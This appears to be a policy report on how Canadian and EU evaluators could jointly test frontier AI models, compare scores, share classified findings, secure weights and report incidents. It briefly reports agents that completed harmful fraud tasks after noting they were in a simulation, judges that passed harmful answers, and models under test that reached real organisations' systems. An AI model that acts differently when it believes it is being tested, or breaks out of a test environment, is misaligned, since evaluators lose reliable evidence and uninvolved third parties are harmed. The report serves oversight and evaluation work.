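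Evaluators can already repeat tests if the tested version of the model is still available. Providers often replace their models, so the team should ask the provider to keep that version available until the EU has finished its checks.

### Computing power from the European supercomputers

As a member of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), Canada can use its supercomputers and its AI and quantum computing resources (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Alice Recoque, a second European machine in the same class as JUPITER, is due in 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026).

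These are exascale machines, which can perform at least 10^18 operations a second, more than enough for an evaluation. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token, so a large test of a billion tokens would need about 8 × 10^20. JUPITER could do this in about 13 minutes at 10^18 operations a second. Generating text uses a machine much less efficiently, but even at a twentieth of that speed the test would take under five hours.

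Training the same model would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or more than a year at 10^18 operations a second. The real time might be shorter because AI chips can work faster with less precise arithmetic, but JUPITER has many other users. Loupia (2026) concludes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Europe and Canada together still cannot match the giant American data centres. This gap matters less for evaluators than for developers.

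A bigger obstacle is that evaluators need a model's weights to run it on JUPITER. Providers of the strongest American models normally keep the weights on their own servers and let others use the models through an interface, so a European supercomputer would do little to help test Mythos 5. Even if a provider agreed to hand over its weights, it might not want them on a machine that many research groups share.

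The supercomputers are best suited to models with public weights. The Montréal team could use them to try many elicitation methods, or to retrain a model and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The AI Office could repeat the work on the same machine with the same files, which would remove several possible causes of disagreement. EuroHPC allocates much of its computing time through calls for applications, and an urgent test may not be able to wait for the next call, so the Canadian institute and the AI Office should apply before they need the time.

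## Running evaluations whose results can be compared

The Montréal team and the AI Office may report different scores for the model's hacking ability even if they test identical files on the same supercomputer and neither makes a mistake. Evaluators make dozens of choices about how to set, run and mark a test, and some of these change the score a great deal. Officials have to rule out those choices and chance as causes of a gap between two results before they treat it as a real disagreement about the model.

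### Why competent teams get different scores

Some of the best public measurements of these effects come from a 2025 exercise in which AI Office staff worked with British and Australian evaluators to test how well two unnamed models, "Model E" and "Model F", could solve hacking puzzles. The teams began with the same settings and then changed one setting at a time (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

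The choice of tasks had the largest effect. Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on InterCode, a set of 79 puzzles, but in only 10.5% on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles. In both sets, the model has to find a hidden string of text on a computer system. Two teams testing this model's hacking ability could therefore report results 57 percentage points apart if one used InterCode and the other used Cybench.

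Wording made less difference. When the evaluators added instructions to reason in more detail, Model E's InterCode score fell to 62.0%, but changes of this kind had no significant effect in a statistical analysis of all the runs. However, one task gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and this error caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

Faults in the test environment were also common. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files or services that didn't respond, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults. Even so, a team that repairs its test environment will tend to record higher scores than one that doesn't.

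The effect of a missing tool can depend on how much computing evaluators allow. When evaluators removed the tool for running Python programs, both models usually found another way to run Python, but token use on InterCode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Under a tight token limit, a model could therefore fail a task it would have completed with the tool.

A larger token limit doesn't always help, though. Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but when the evaluators doubled the limit, its success rate barely changed, because the model had mostly been repeating itself without making progress. Current models can work productively for much longer, so a limit that was generous in 2025 may no longer be enough.

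Models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average InterCode score by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because two other settings already stopped it from choosing very unlikely tokens. Another team would therefore need to know those settings as well as the temperature.

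Chance also affects individual tasks. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed the same tasks on others. Evaluators have to decide whether to report the average or to give credit for a single success. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

Both 20% and 89% are correct. The lower figure applies to a system that locks an intruder out after one failed attempt, and the higher one to a system that allows repeated attempts.

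A computer can mark these puzzles because the string is either right or wrong, but it is harder to decide whether an answer is safe. Many evaluators have a second model mark the answers, which is cheap but adds that model's errors to the result. The language of the test can change both the answers and the marking. Unless the teams have checked that their models' fingerprints match, they may be testing different versions.

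### The International Network's joint exercises

The hacking tests were half of the International Network's third joint exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three exercises, based on the published reports.

| Exercise | Models | What the evaluators tested | Canada's documented role | The EU's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
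| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | None | None |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts; a separate cybersecurity strand | Translation, marking and analysis, including Cantonese and Farsi | Input on discussions and the cybersecurity analysis |
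| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed: two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking puzzles | Farsi translation, marking and analysis; study of the hacking logs | Ran hacking tests and studied the logs |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the pilot. In the American part, the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave input, but the published report names only these three countries.

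In the second exercise, Singapore tested two models on requests involving privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15 points. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

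The evaluators also compared an AI judge with the human markers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and more than 5% in six of the ten languages overall. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway.

While analysing the Cantonese results, the Canadian evaluators found a problem that would also arise in an EU-Canada test. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and copyright in his work expired in Canada at the start of 2016. His work is still protected in the EU, where copyright generally lasts for 70 years after an author's death. A Canadian marker could therefore accept an answer that a European marker would have to reject, even if both applied the same rule correctly.

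The other half of the third exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The evaluators tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a request to post messages from a file where one message included a password.

Across the nine languages, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools, so a low pass rate could make a merely clumsy agent look dangerous. French evaluators tried additional measures, including how effectively an agent completes a harmful task once it has agreed to it, which would be more useful to a regulator than the overall pass rate.

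AI judges did worse here than in the previous exercise. Two judges disagreed with human markers on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified it as harmless. The agents sometimes wrote that they were in a simulation and carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world. Scores from such runs are weak evidence of what an agent would do outside the test.

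The AI Office's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the third, it was one of only three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Canadian institute has shown in public that it can translate, mark and interpret a test, but Canada and Kenya are the only members with no documented run of a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues caution that a report may leave out work that a member did, and that Canada may have specialised by agreement.

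Adan and colleagues found no later published joint exercise as of October 2026. The network, also known as NAAIMES, has instead moved towards written guidance. Its members met companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, according to the US standards agency (NIST, 2026). In July 2026 the network published its advice on the subject in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026).

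### What to fix beforehand and what to disclose afterwards

The network's guidance covers the purpose of an evaluation and the choice of tests right after its introduction. This order is sensible because a test of whether a model can help a beginner may be a poor measure of its value to an expert. Under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluations should be rigorous and reproducible, but the Code does not specify the questions or scoring, so the Montréal and Brussels teams would have to agree on these themselves. The problems in the joint exercises suggest that they would need to settle at least the following.

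| Subject | What the protocol fixes | What the report discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim to test and the score that would cause concern | How far the result supports the claim |
| Model | The exact version and the safeguards left on | The model's fingerprint and any change during the test |
| Tasks | The list of tasks, or the rule for drawing them, and their exact wording | How many tasks the team used, which it dropped and why |
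| Elicitation | Instructions, tools, token limit and all randomness settings | The values used and the alternatives the team tried first |
| Attempts | The number for each task and the way to combine them | The result of every attempt |
| Environment | A check that each task is solvable in the test environment | Crashes, missing files and blocked connections |
| Scoring | Rules for refusals, partial success and technical failures | Who or what marked the answers, and how often an AI judge disagreed with people |
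| Language and law | How to adapt each task, and which country's law applies | Who translated and checked the tasks |
| Statistics | The number of tasks and what to do if a result is close to the alarm level | The margin of error as well as the score |

Before they see any results, the teams should agree on the rules for dropping tasks. The mistaken file name is a good reason to exclude a task, but a team that looks for faults only in the tasks its model failed will raise the score, and one that looks only at the successes will lower it.

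They should also run a few of the same tasks before the main test. In the hacking strand, the three teams ran a common baseline to check that their systems were set up consistently. If the Montréal and Brussels teams get very different results on an easy task, they can fix the cause in an afternoon, which is much faster and less embarrassing than finding it after both have published.

Not all of this belongs in a public report. The exact tasks and the most effective instructions should go only to the other team.

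### When a gap may be chance

Suppose both teams follow the protocol perfectly. Each draws 200 different tasks from the same large pool and makes one attempt at each. The Montréal team scores 62% and the Brussels team 54%.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the teams drew new tasks and ran the test again. For the difference between the two scores, it is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) = 0.049

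The 8-point gap is therefore about 1.6 times its standard error of 4.9 points, and statisticians usually want about twice the standard error before they reject chance as an explanation. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 18 points, so it is quite possible that the two teams' methods are equally good at bringing out the model's ability.

Suppose the EU and Canada have agreed to treat 58% as an alarm level. The 95% interval is about 55% to 69% for the Montréal team and 47% to 61% for the Brussels team. Both intervals contain 58%, so neither team has shown whether the model's true score is above or below that level. Officials who looked only at the scores would raise the alarm in Canada but not in the EU.

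The protocol can prevent this by stating in advance how to treat an uncertain result. Under a cautious rule, officials would raise the alarm whenever the top of the interval is above 58%, so both teams' results would trigger it. This rule would produce more false alarms, but the teams could reduce them by running more tasks.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 62% and 54%, at the usual 5% significance level, each team would need about this many tasks:

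(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.08² ≈ 590

That is nearly three times as many as they ran, and good hacking tasks take a lot of work to write. Repeating the same 200 tasks three times would reduce the error from the model's randomness, but not the error from having drawn an unusually easy or hard set of tasks.

Running identical tasks is a cheaper solution. When the teams use different tasks, one of them may simply get an easier set. With the same tasks, that source of error disappears, and only the tasks on which the teams got different results affect the comparison. Say that both teams succeed on 104 of the 200 tasks and both fail on 72. The Montréal team alone succeeds on 20, and the Brussels team alone on 4. The scores are still 62% and 54%, but the standard error of the difference is now:

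√(20 + 4 − (20 − 4)² / 200) / 200 = 0.024

The gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The teams also know which 24 tasks to examine. If most of the Montréal team's extra successes needed a tool that the Brussels team hadn't installed, the teams have found the reason for the gap.

Using identical tasks does not make either team's score a more precise measure of the model's ability across the whole pool. Each team's interval is as wide as before, so the result could still fall on either side of the alarm level. In the fraud and leak tests, which had 156 tasks in each language, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

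A perfect result can mislead too. Imagine that the Montréal team makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The team therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rate of about 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million such requests. If the 300 attempts were small variations on one request, they would not be independent, and the evidence would be even weaker.

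### The Paris call of 9 November 2026

In the Paris call for AI safety and security, several governments promised to make evaluation results easier to compare. The call followed a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed first, and the Dutch government's list of the following day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

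The EU member states Finland, France and the Netherlands signed, but the EU itself did not. The AI Office has therefore made none of these promises, although the Prime Minister of Canada described the text as still open to new endorsements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere were among the companies that signed. Stanciuc reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed by 10 November, although the US treasury secretary had taken part in the discussions.

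The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to build on existing frameworks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. It would focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. These subjects overlap with three of the four risks that providers must always consider under the EU's Code, but leave out the fourth, harmful manipulation. A provider's evaluations for the EU could therefore supply much of what the framework needs.

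The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They suggest it could hold adversarial testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. They think the International Network could help make methods and results more comparable and accessible.

The signatories left most of the practical decisions for later. The declaration contains no deadline, no draft of the format and no definition of a sensitive finding, and it doesn't name anyone to run the repository. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk, so two governments could publish results in the same format and still disagree about whether a result of 58% is alarming.

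Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the official Dutch version list verification among the areas in which the signatories want immediate results. The official Canadian version omits it from that sentence, perhaps only because it reflects an earlier draft. Canadian and European officials should check that they are working from the same text.

A public repository could also make the tests unreliable even if no developer means to cheat, because companies collect web pages in bulk as training data. Evaluators could publish their methods and retired tasks but keep current tasks private.

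### One shared protocol or several methods

There are good reasons to use a single protocol. If two teams use different tasks, tools and scoring rules, nobody can tell which of these explains a gap between their results. A shared protocol narrows the possible causes. It also avoids developing the same test twice and makes it harder for a provider to choose the evaluator whose method gives the most favourable score. Any future accreditation system would need something similar, since an assessor has to check a laboratory's work against a written method.

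A shared protocol also spreads its mistakes. If both teams used the task with the wrong file name, both would record the failures, and their agreement would seem to confirm the result. A lenient AI judge would have the same effect. In the agent exercise, French evaluators rewrote the judge's instructions after realising that the instructions asked it to work out something the evaluators already knew. Evaluators who follow a protocol without questioning it are less likely to make such improvements.

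Suppose that each team's test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the causes of those misses are entirely independent, the chance that both teams miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If both use the same flawed method, the chance could be as high as 20%. In practice it would fall between these figures, because even separate teams read the same research and often use the same software.

Adan and colleagues add that, in all three exercises, the members that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Members that helped design a test did not gain the same control. For example, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the evaluators who knew those languages had little say over the scoring tools. The people most likely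 to spot the errors were therefore in a poor position to correct them, though this doesn't prove that the division of work caused the errors. A protocol written in Brussels and handed to Montréal could have the same weakness.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest mutual recognition of results, but also that the British institute and the AI Office could interpret the same evaluation separately when the method is uncertain. Methods for testing hacking ability are still uncertain enough to justify some duplication.

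The Montréal and Brussels teams could divide their test into two parts. In the first, both would run the same core tasks with the same settings. A large gap between their results would probably mean that one team had made a mistake in running the test. In the second, each team would choose its own tasks and elicitation methods. A gap in this part would suggest that one team had found an ability the other missed.

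When judging whether a model has a dangerous ability, officials should usually give more weight to the higher score, since the lower one may only reflect weaker elicitation. But the highest of several scores is also the most likely to have benefited from luck, so the other team should repeat the successful method on new tasks before anyone relies on that score.

English and French would be the obvious languages for a first joint test, since both are official languages of Canada and the EU. The teams should budget for human markers, because even in French the AI judge in the second exercise disagreed with people on 8.3% of answers. Canada should also do its own run of the model this time, so that the AI Office has a complete Canadian result to check.

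## Protecting models and findings, and sharing incident reports

If the Montréal team finds that a model can break into the control systems of a power grid, the AI Office needs to know quickly. But the team's full report may contain working attack instructions, unpublished test questions and the provider's trade secrets. Before the test, the team should decide what it will send, what it will show only to visitors and what it will only summarise.

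### What to send, show or summarise

| Material | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods, such as scoring rules and testing software | Send or publish them | Others can check and reuse them at little risk |
| Unpublished test questions | Send them only to the team that will run them; let other officials read them on site | A leaked question can end up in a model's training data |
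| A provider's trade secrets | Ask the provider to send them, or share only a conclusion | The evaluator usually promised to keep them confidential |
| Dangerous findings on hacking or biological weapons | Send the conclusion at once; let security-cleared visitors see the details | Many officials need the warning, but few need to repeat the attack |
| Weights | Leave them where they are and let visiting staff test them there | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |

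A short conclusion can still be useful. For example, the team might report that a named version of the model took control of a simulated substation in 14 of 20 attempts without human help. Officials could act on that, and a criminal would learn little from it. But the AI Office can't check the result from the conclusion alone, so one of its evaluators with the right clearance should be able to travel to Montréal, read the logs and watch the team repeat an attempt.

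Details about hacking and biology need different treatment. The team should send the details of an attack to whoever maintains the software, so that they can repair the flaw. Very few people should ever receive dangerous laboratory instructions, because nobody can repair human biology in the same way and the instructions may stay dangerous for decades.

For sensitive material that isn't classified, the teams can use the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling system that cybersecurity teams around the world already use. Red information is only for the people it is addressed to. Recipients may share amber information within their organisation and with clients who need it, green information with their wider professional community, and clear information with anyone. The labels have no legal force, but staff can apply one in seconds.

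### What the AI Office may tell Canada

Article 78 of the AI Act protects the trade secrets, source code and other confidential information that officials obtain under the Act. Officials must secure the information and delete it when they no longer need it. The rule also covers information that providers send under the Code of Practice, according to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. EU officials therefore can't simply send an incident report or a Model Report to Canada.

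Paragraph 5, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces, makes an exception. The Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if the exchange is necessary, it respects international and trade agreements, and the recipient's country has a confidentiality arrangement with the EU that guarantees adequate protection. Canada and the Commission have not announced such an arrangement for AI.

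Even with an arrangement, the Canadian AI Safety Institute may not qualify as a regulatory authority. The Act does not define the term, but it ordinarily means a body that makes or enforces rules, and the institute does neither. The best argument that it qualifies is that it belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a department that does regulate, for example by licensing radio frequencies. The Commission could sign an arrangement with the department and name the institute as the office that receives the information. This would be reasonable but risky, because the department doesn't regulate AI models and a provider could challenge the transfer.

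The AI Office could avoid the problem by asking each provider for permission to share specified parts of its Model Report with the institute, since a provider can waive the confidentiality of its own secrets. Providers that already work with the institute have little reason to refuse, but others may well do so. In that case, Canada would need either a law that gives some Canadian body authority over AI models or a change to Article 78.

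Under paragraph 4, the confidentiality rules do not affect the Commission's existing rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings", including in cross-border cooperation. The legislators may have been thinking mainly of cooperation inside the EU. The paragraph creates no new power to send trade secrets abroad, but a warning can name a model and a danger without revealing a trade secret.

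Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues more broadly that companies can often obstruct regulators just by claiming that something is a trade secret. This criticism now applies less to the AI Office's own access, since a provider that refuses a formal demand risks a fine. It still applies strongly to sharing with Canada, because someone has to check the provider's secrecy claims line by line before the AI Office passes on a document, and a small office may decide it doesn't have the time.

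Article 78 does not stop the institute from sending information to Brussels, but the institute must check whether its contract with the developer, Canadian law or a security classification on the finding does.

### The agreement on classified information

Canada and the EU already have a treaty for exchanging classified information. The Government of Canada's *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on Security Procedures* (2019) dates it to 4 December 2017. The treaty covers the European Commission, including the AI Office, and the whole Canadian federal government, including the institute.

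The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on security procedures* (2017) sets out how an exchange works. Suppose the Canadian government classifies the Montréal team's report as Secret:

1. Canada confirms in writing that the EU can protect the report properly.
2. It marks the report Secret, which the EU treats as equivalent to its own SECRET UE level, and adds any further limits on its use.
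3. It sends the report through the Central Registry of the Council, which forwards it to EU institutions and member states. If Canada wants only named officials at the AI Office to see it, it can use the Commission's registry instead.
4. The recipients must have both a security clearance and a need to know.
5. They may not declassify the report or pass it to anyone outside the listed institutions without Canada's written consent. If they lose it, they must tell Canada immediately.

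ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is not on the list of institutions, so the AI Office would need Canada's consent before showing it the report. University researchers and the staff of CIFAR, which coordinates the institute's academic research, are outside the federal government, so they would need clearances and secure premises to work on most classified material from the EU.

The AI Office may use the report only for the purpose for which Canada provided it. If Canada sent it as a warning to protect power grids, the Commission could not use it to build a case against the provider without Canada's agreement. Canada should state in the covering note whether the AI Office may use the report for enforcement.

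The treaty also helps Canada more than the EU with information that is sensitive but not classified. Canada marks such information "Protected" when its release could harm a Canadian person, organisation or public interest. Cohere's trade secrets could qualify, and the EU has promised to safeguard them. There is no matching category for commercial secrets that the EU sends to Canada. Officials in Brussels could mark a Model Report "Restricted" to fill the gap, but classification is meant to protect the interests of the EU and its member states, not those of a company.

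Security offices have already negotiated many of the practical details. According to the Council of the European Union (2017), an implementing arrangement covers the two Canadian departments responsible for foreign affairs and public works, and the security offices of the Council, the Commission and the EEAS. The institute should start with those offices rather than draft its own rules. Canada and the EU can also add terms for a particular field. For example, their defence procurement agreement has its own article on classified information, according to the contents listed in Lexaris' *Agreement between the European Union and Canada* (2026).

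Canada has a separate agreement with Spain, in force since 15 April 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). Canada could use it to send secret information to Spain, but it would be a poor route to the AI Office, because Spain would still need Canada's consent to pass the information on.

Officials can discuss these dangers under the Security and Defence Partnership, which Canada and the EU signed in June 2025. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint declaration following the fourth Canada-European Union Joint Ministerial Committee Meeting* lists cyber and hybrid threats among the partnership's subjects and mentions a regular Security and Defence Dialogue. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders promised to carry out the partnership faster and to improve early warning of threats to democracy. Officials could add AI models to the Dialogue's agenda but would still rely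 on the 2017 treaty to exchange classified reports.

### Secrets that belong to someone else

Canada may learn about a dangerous model from an ally and be unable to tell the EU. Britain and Canada plan to send each other sensitive reports on AI through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Its members follow originator control, under which the country that produced information decides who else may have it.

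Suppose British evaluators discover that a model can disable a common industrial controller, and they tell Canada in a classified report. Canada can't forward the report to Brussels. It also can't remove the British name and send a summary, because the information still belongs to Britain. The restriction still applies to the information if Canadian analysts use it in their own report.

Canada can ask Britain for permission, or for a shorter version that Britain has cleared for wider release. It can also suggest that Britain tell the EU directly. EUR-Lex lists a separate agreement on classified information between the EU and the United Kingdom, so a legal channel for this exists. Any of these options could take hours or weeks, depending on who has to approve it.

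If the Montréal team found the same weakness independently, the finding would belong to Canada, and the government could share it. But if the team knew where to look because of the British report, Canada should ask before sharing it. The fingerprint of the test plan, which the team sends to the AI Office before testing, can help show that the idea was the team's own.

Originator control also protects the EU. Under the 2017 treaty, Canada may not give classified EU information to the United Kingdom or the United States without the EU's written consent. If Canada could pass it on freely, European officials would have good reason to share very little.

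Publishing is sometimes the simplest way to share information. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies jointly called on organisations to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI, as the Cabinet Office notes. Because this advice was public, the EU could read it too.

### What the public can ask to see

Both sides have access-to-information laws, so someone may request a document they have exchanged. Canada's Access to Information Act requires a department to withhold information it received in confidence from a foreign government or an international organisation of states, unless the sender agrees to its release or has already published it. The EU should count as such an organisation. The department must also withhold a company's trade secrets unless the company consents. But if the Montréal team works at a university, Québec's access law applies instead.

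Protection for Canadian documents is less certain in Brussels. Under the EU's access regulation of 2001, the Commission must refuse a request if release would harm public security or international relations. It can also refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, but not if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission normally consults Canada before it releases a Canadian document, but it makes the final decision. Canada has a veto only over documents classified as Confidential or higher.

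The institute would prefer that a request to release its documents be rejected, but it shouldn't assume this will happen. It can put the conclusion and the attack details in separate documents, so that releasing the conclusion does no harm. It should also mark confidential documents clearly, since an official handling a request two years later won't otherwise know that the sender expected them to stay confidential.

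### Protecting the weights

A large model is surprisingly easy to carry. The invented model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes, and it would fit on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in:

(400 × 10^9 × 2 × 8) / 10^10 = 640 seconds

The theft would take about 11 minutes. If the evaluators limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, it would take more than seven days, giving them time to notice. The limit would hardly inconvenience them, because a text-based test needs much less capacity than that.

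Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and the physical equipment that holds it. Under the Code, providers specify which attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders and disloyal employees, and then choose measures strong enough to stop them. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, providers must keep a secure register of every device and place where they store the parameters of unreleased models. They must also prevent copying to devices they don't manage, protect the parameters in storage and in transit, and restrict and inspect access to data centres. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for providers' own policies, includes encryption of the parameters.

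These measures continue until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

A provider that follows the Code and gives the Montréal team a copy of a model's weights would have to list the team's computer in its register and have some control over that computer. If a test needs the weights, the contract should specify where the copy is, who can access it and when the team must delete it.

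No Canadian law requires developers to protect model weights. Signatories to Canada's voluntary code agree to assess their cybersecurity weaknesses and take proportionate measures, but the code has none of the detail in the EU's Code. Privacy law requires companies to safeguard personal information, so it covers weights only to the extent that they contain such information. Federal security rules protect material held by the institute, but not the copy on a developer's own servers. A Canadian developer that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU must meet the EU's standard anyway, so it has little reason to protect the same weights less carefully in Canada.

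### When a test reaches the real world

Testing can also cause harm. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, models under test reached the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part. In its exercises, the Montréal team instructs a model to break into computers, so a single mistaken connection could result in a criminal break-in to an uninvolved party's system.

The team has to prevent this through the network, because instructions to the model are not enough. If the team tells a model that everything around it is simulated, the model may treat a real server as one more target. The team should give the test computers no route to the internet and provide local copies of any software or websites the model needs. Passwords in the exercise should work nowhere else. Before each run, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm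 that the attempt fails.

The test computers cannot be completely isolated if the model runs on the provider's servers, because they have to exchange messages with those servers. The team can allow that one connection and block all others. It should also limit what tools on the provider's side can do, since a model with a web browser there could reach the internet without going through the team's network.

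An isolated model may score lower than it would in the hands of a real attacker, because it can't search the web or download tools. The team can reduce this problem by copying more of the internet into the test environment, and it should report what was missing. Isolation is still worthwhile for hacking tests, because a somewhat low score is much easier to correct than a break-in.

The partners also need to agree who is responsible. Imagine that the Montréal team runs an American model on a supercomputer in Germany and the model gets into a French hospital. The provider, the institute, the supercomputer's operator and the AI Office might each assume that one of the others had called the hospital. A written plan should name:

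- the person who can stop the test at any hour, without asking permission;
- the person who calls the affected organisation;
- the person who preserves the logs;
- the organisation that reports to each authority;
- the organisation that pays for the damage.

The team that controls the test network is the natural choice to stop the test and make the call, because it will usually notice a problem first. The provider should also be able to cut off the model. In the Paris declaration, the Dutch government lists developers' promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Such mechanisms would help if the provider hosts the model, but not if the evaluators run their own copy.

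The hospital keeps its right to sue even if a memorandum between the governments settles which of them pays, so the partners should check their insurance before they start.

### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Code sets deadlines for these reports.

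| Incident | First report under the EU's Code | Nearest duty in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | None for the model's developer |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Businesses must report privacy breaches that risk significant harm, as soon as feasible |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Makers of medical devices must report within 10 days |
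| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same medical device rule covers serious harm to health |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). If the incident continues, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. It keeps the records for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

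The duty sets no fixed number of days for a provider that hasn't signed the Code. Separate rules will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report to national authorities once the postponed high-risk rules apply. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, those authorities must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

Companies may hesitate to report incidents because they fear a fine. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. The doubt is fair, because the AI Office can ask questions about a reported incident, and the answers could lead to a penalty. But staying silent is riskier, since failing to report is itself a breach and the news may come out anyway.

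In Canada, a developer can choose to report incidents to the institute or to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The voluntary code asks signatories to keep a database of incidents but does not ask them to send it to the government. A short legal provision requiring providers to send Canada a copy of any incident report they send to the AI Office would add almost no work for them.

Canada and the other signatories of the Paris declaration see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI and early signs of serious harm. They committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the EU itself did not sign.

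### One incident, hour by hour

In this invented incident, criminals use an AI agent to attack a substation in Québec. The agent runs on a model with systemic risk that is sold in both markets, and the model's American provider has signed the Code. A Belgian grid operator uses the same control software as the substation.

| Hour | What happens | Who knows that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack destroys several transformers | Only the criminals |
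| 6 | The utility calls the police and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Only the criminals |
| 20 | Investigators find the agent's instructions on a seized server and call the provider | Canadian investigators and the provider |
| 30 | The Montréal team repeats the attack in a test; the government classifies its report as Secret | The institute as well |
| 44 | The institute is still waiting for the written security confirmation and the name of a cleared official at the AI Office | Nobody new |
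| 60 | The criminals attack the Belgian operator | Nobody new |
| 68 | The provider's first report is due at the AI Office | The AI Office |
| 84 | The Belgian operator's early warning is due at its national authority | Belgian authorities, if they have made the connection |

The Belgian deadline comes from the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which gives operators of essential services 24 hours to send an early warning. In this example, the warning arrives eight hours after the second attack even though everyone has met every deadline.

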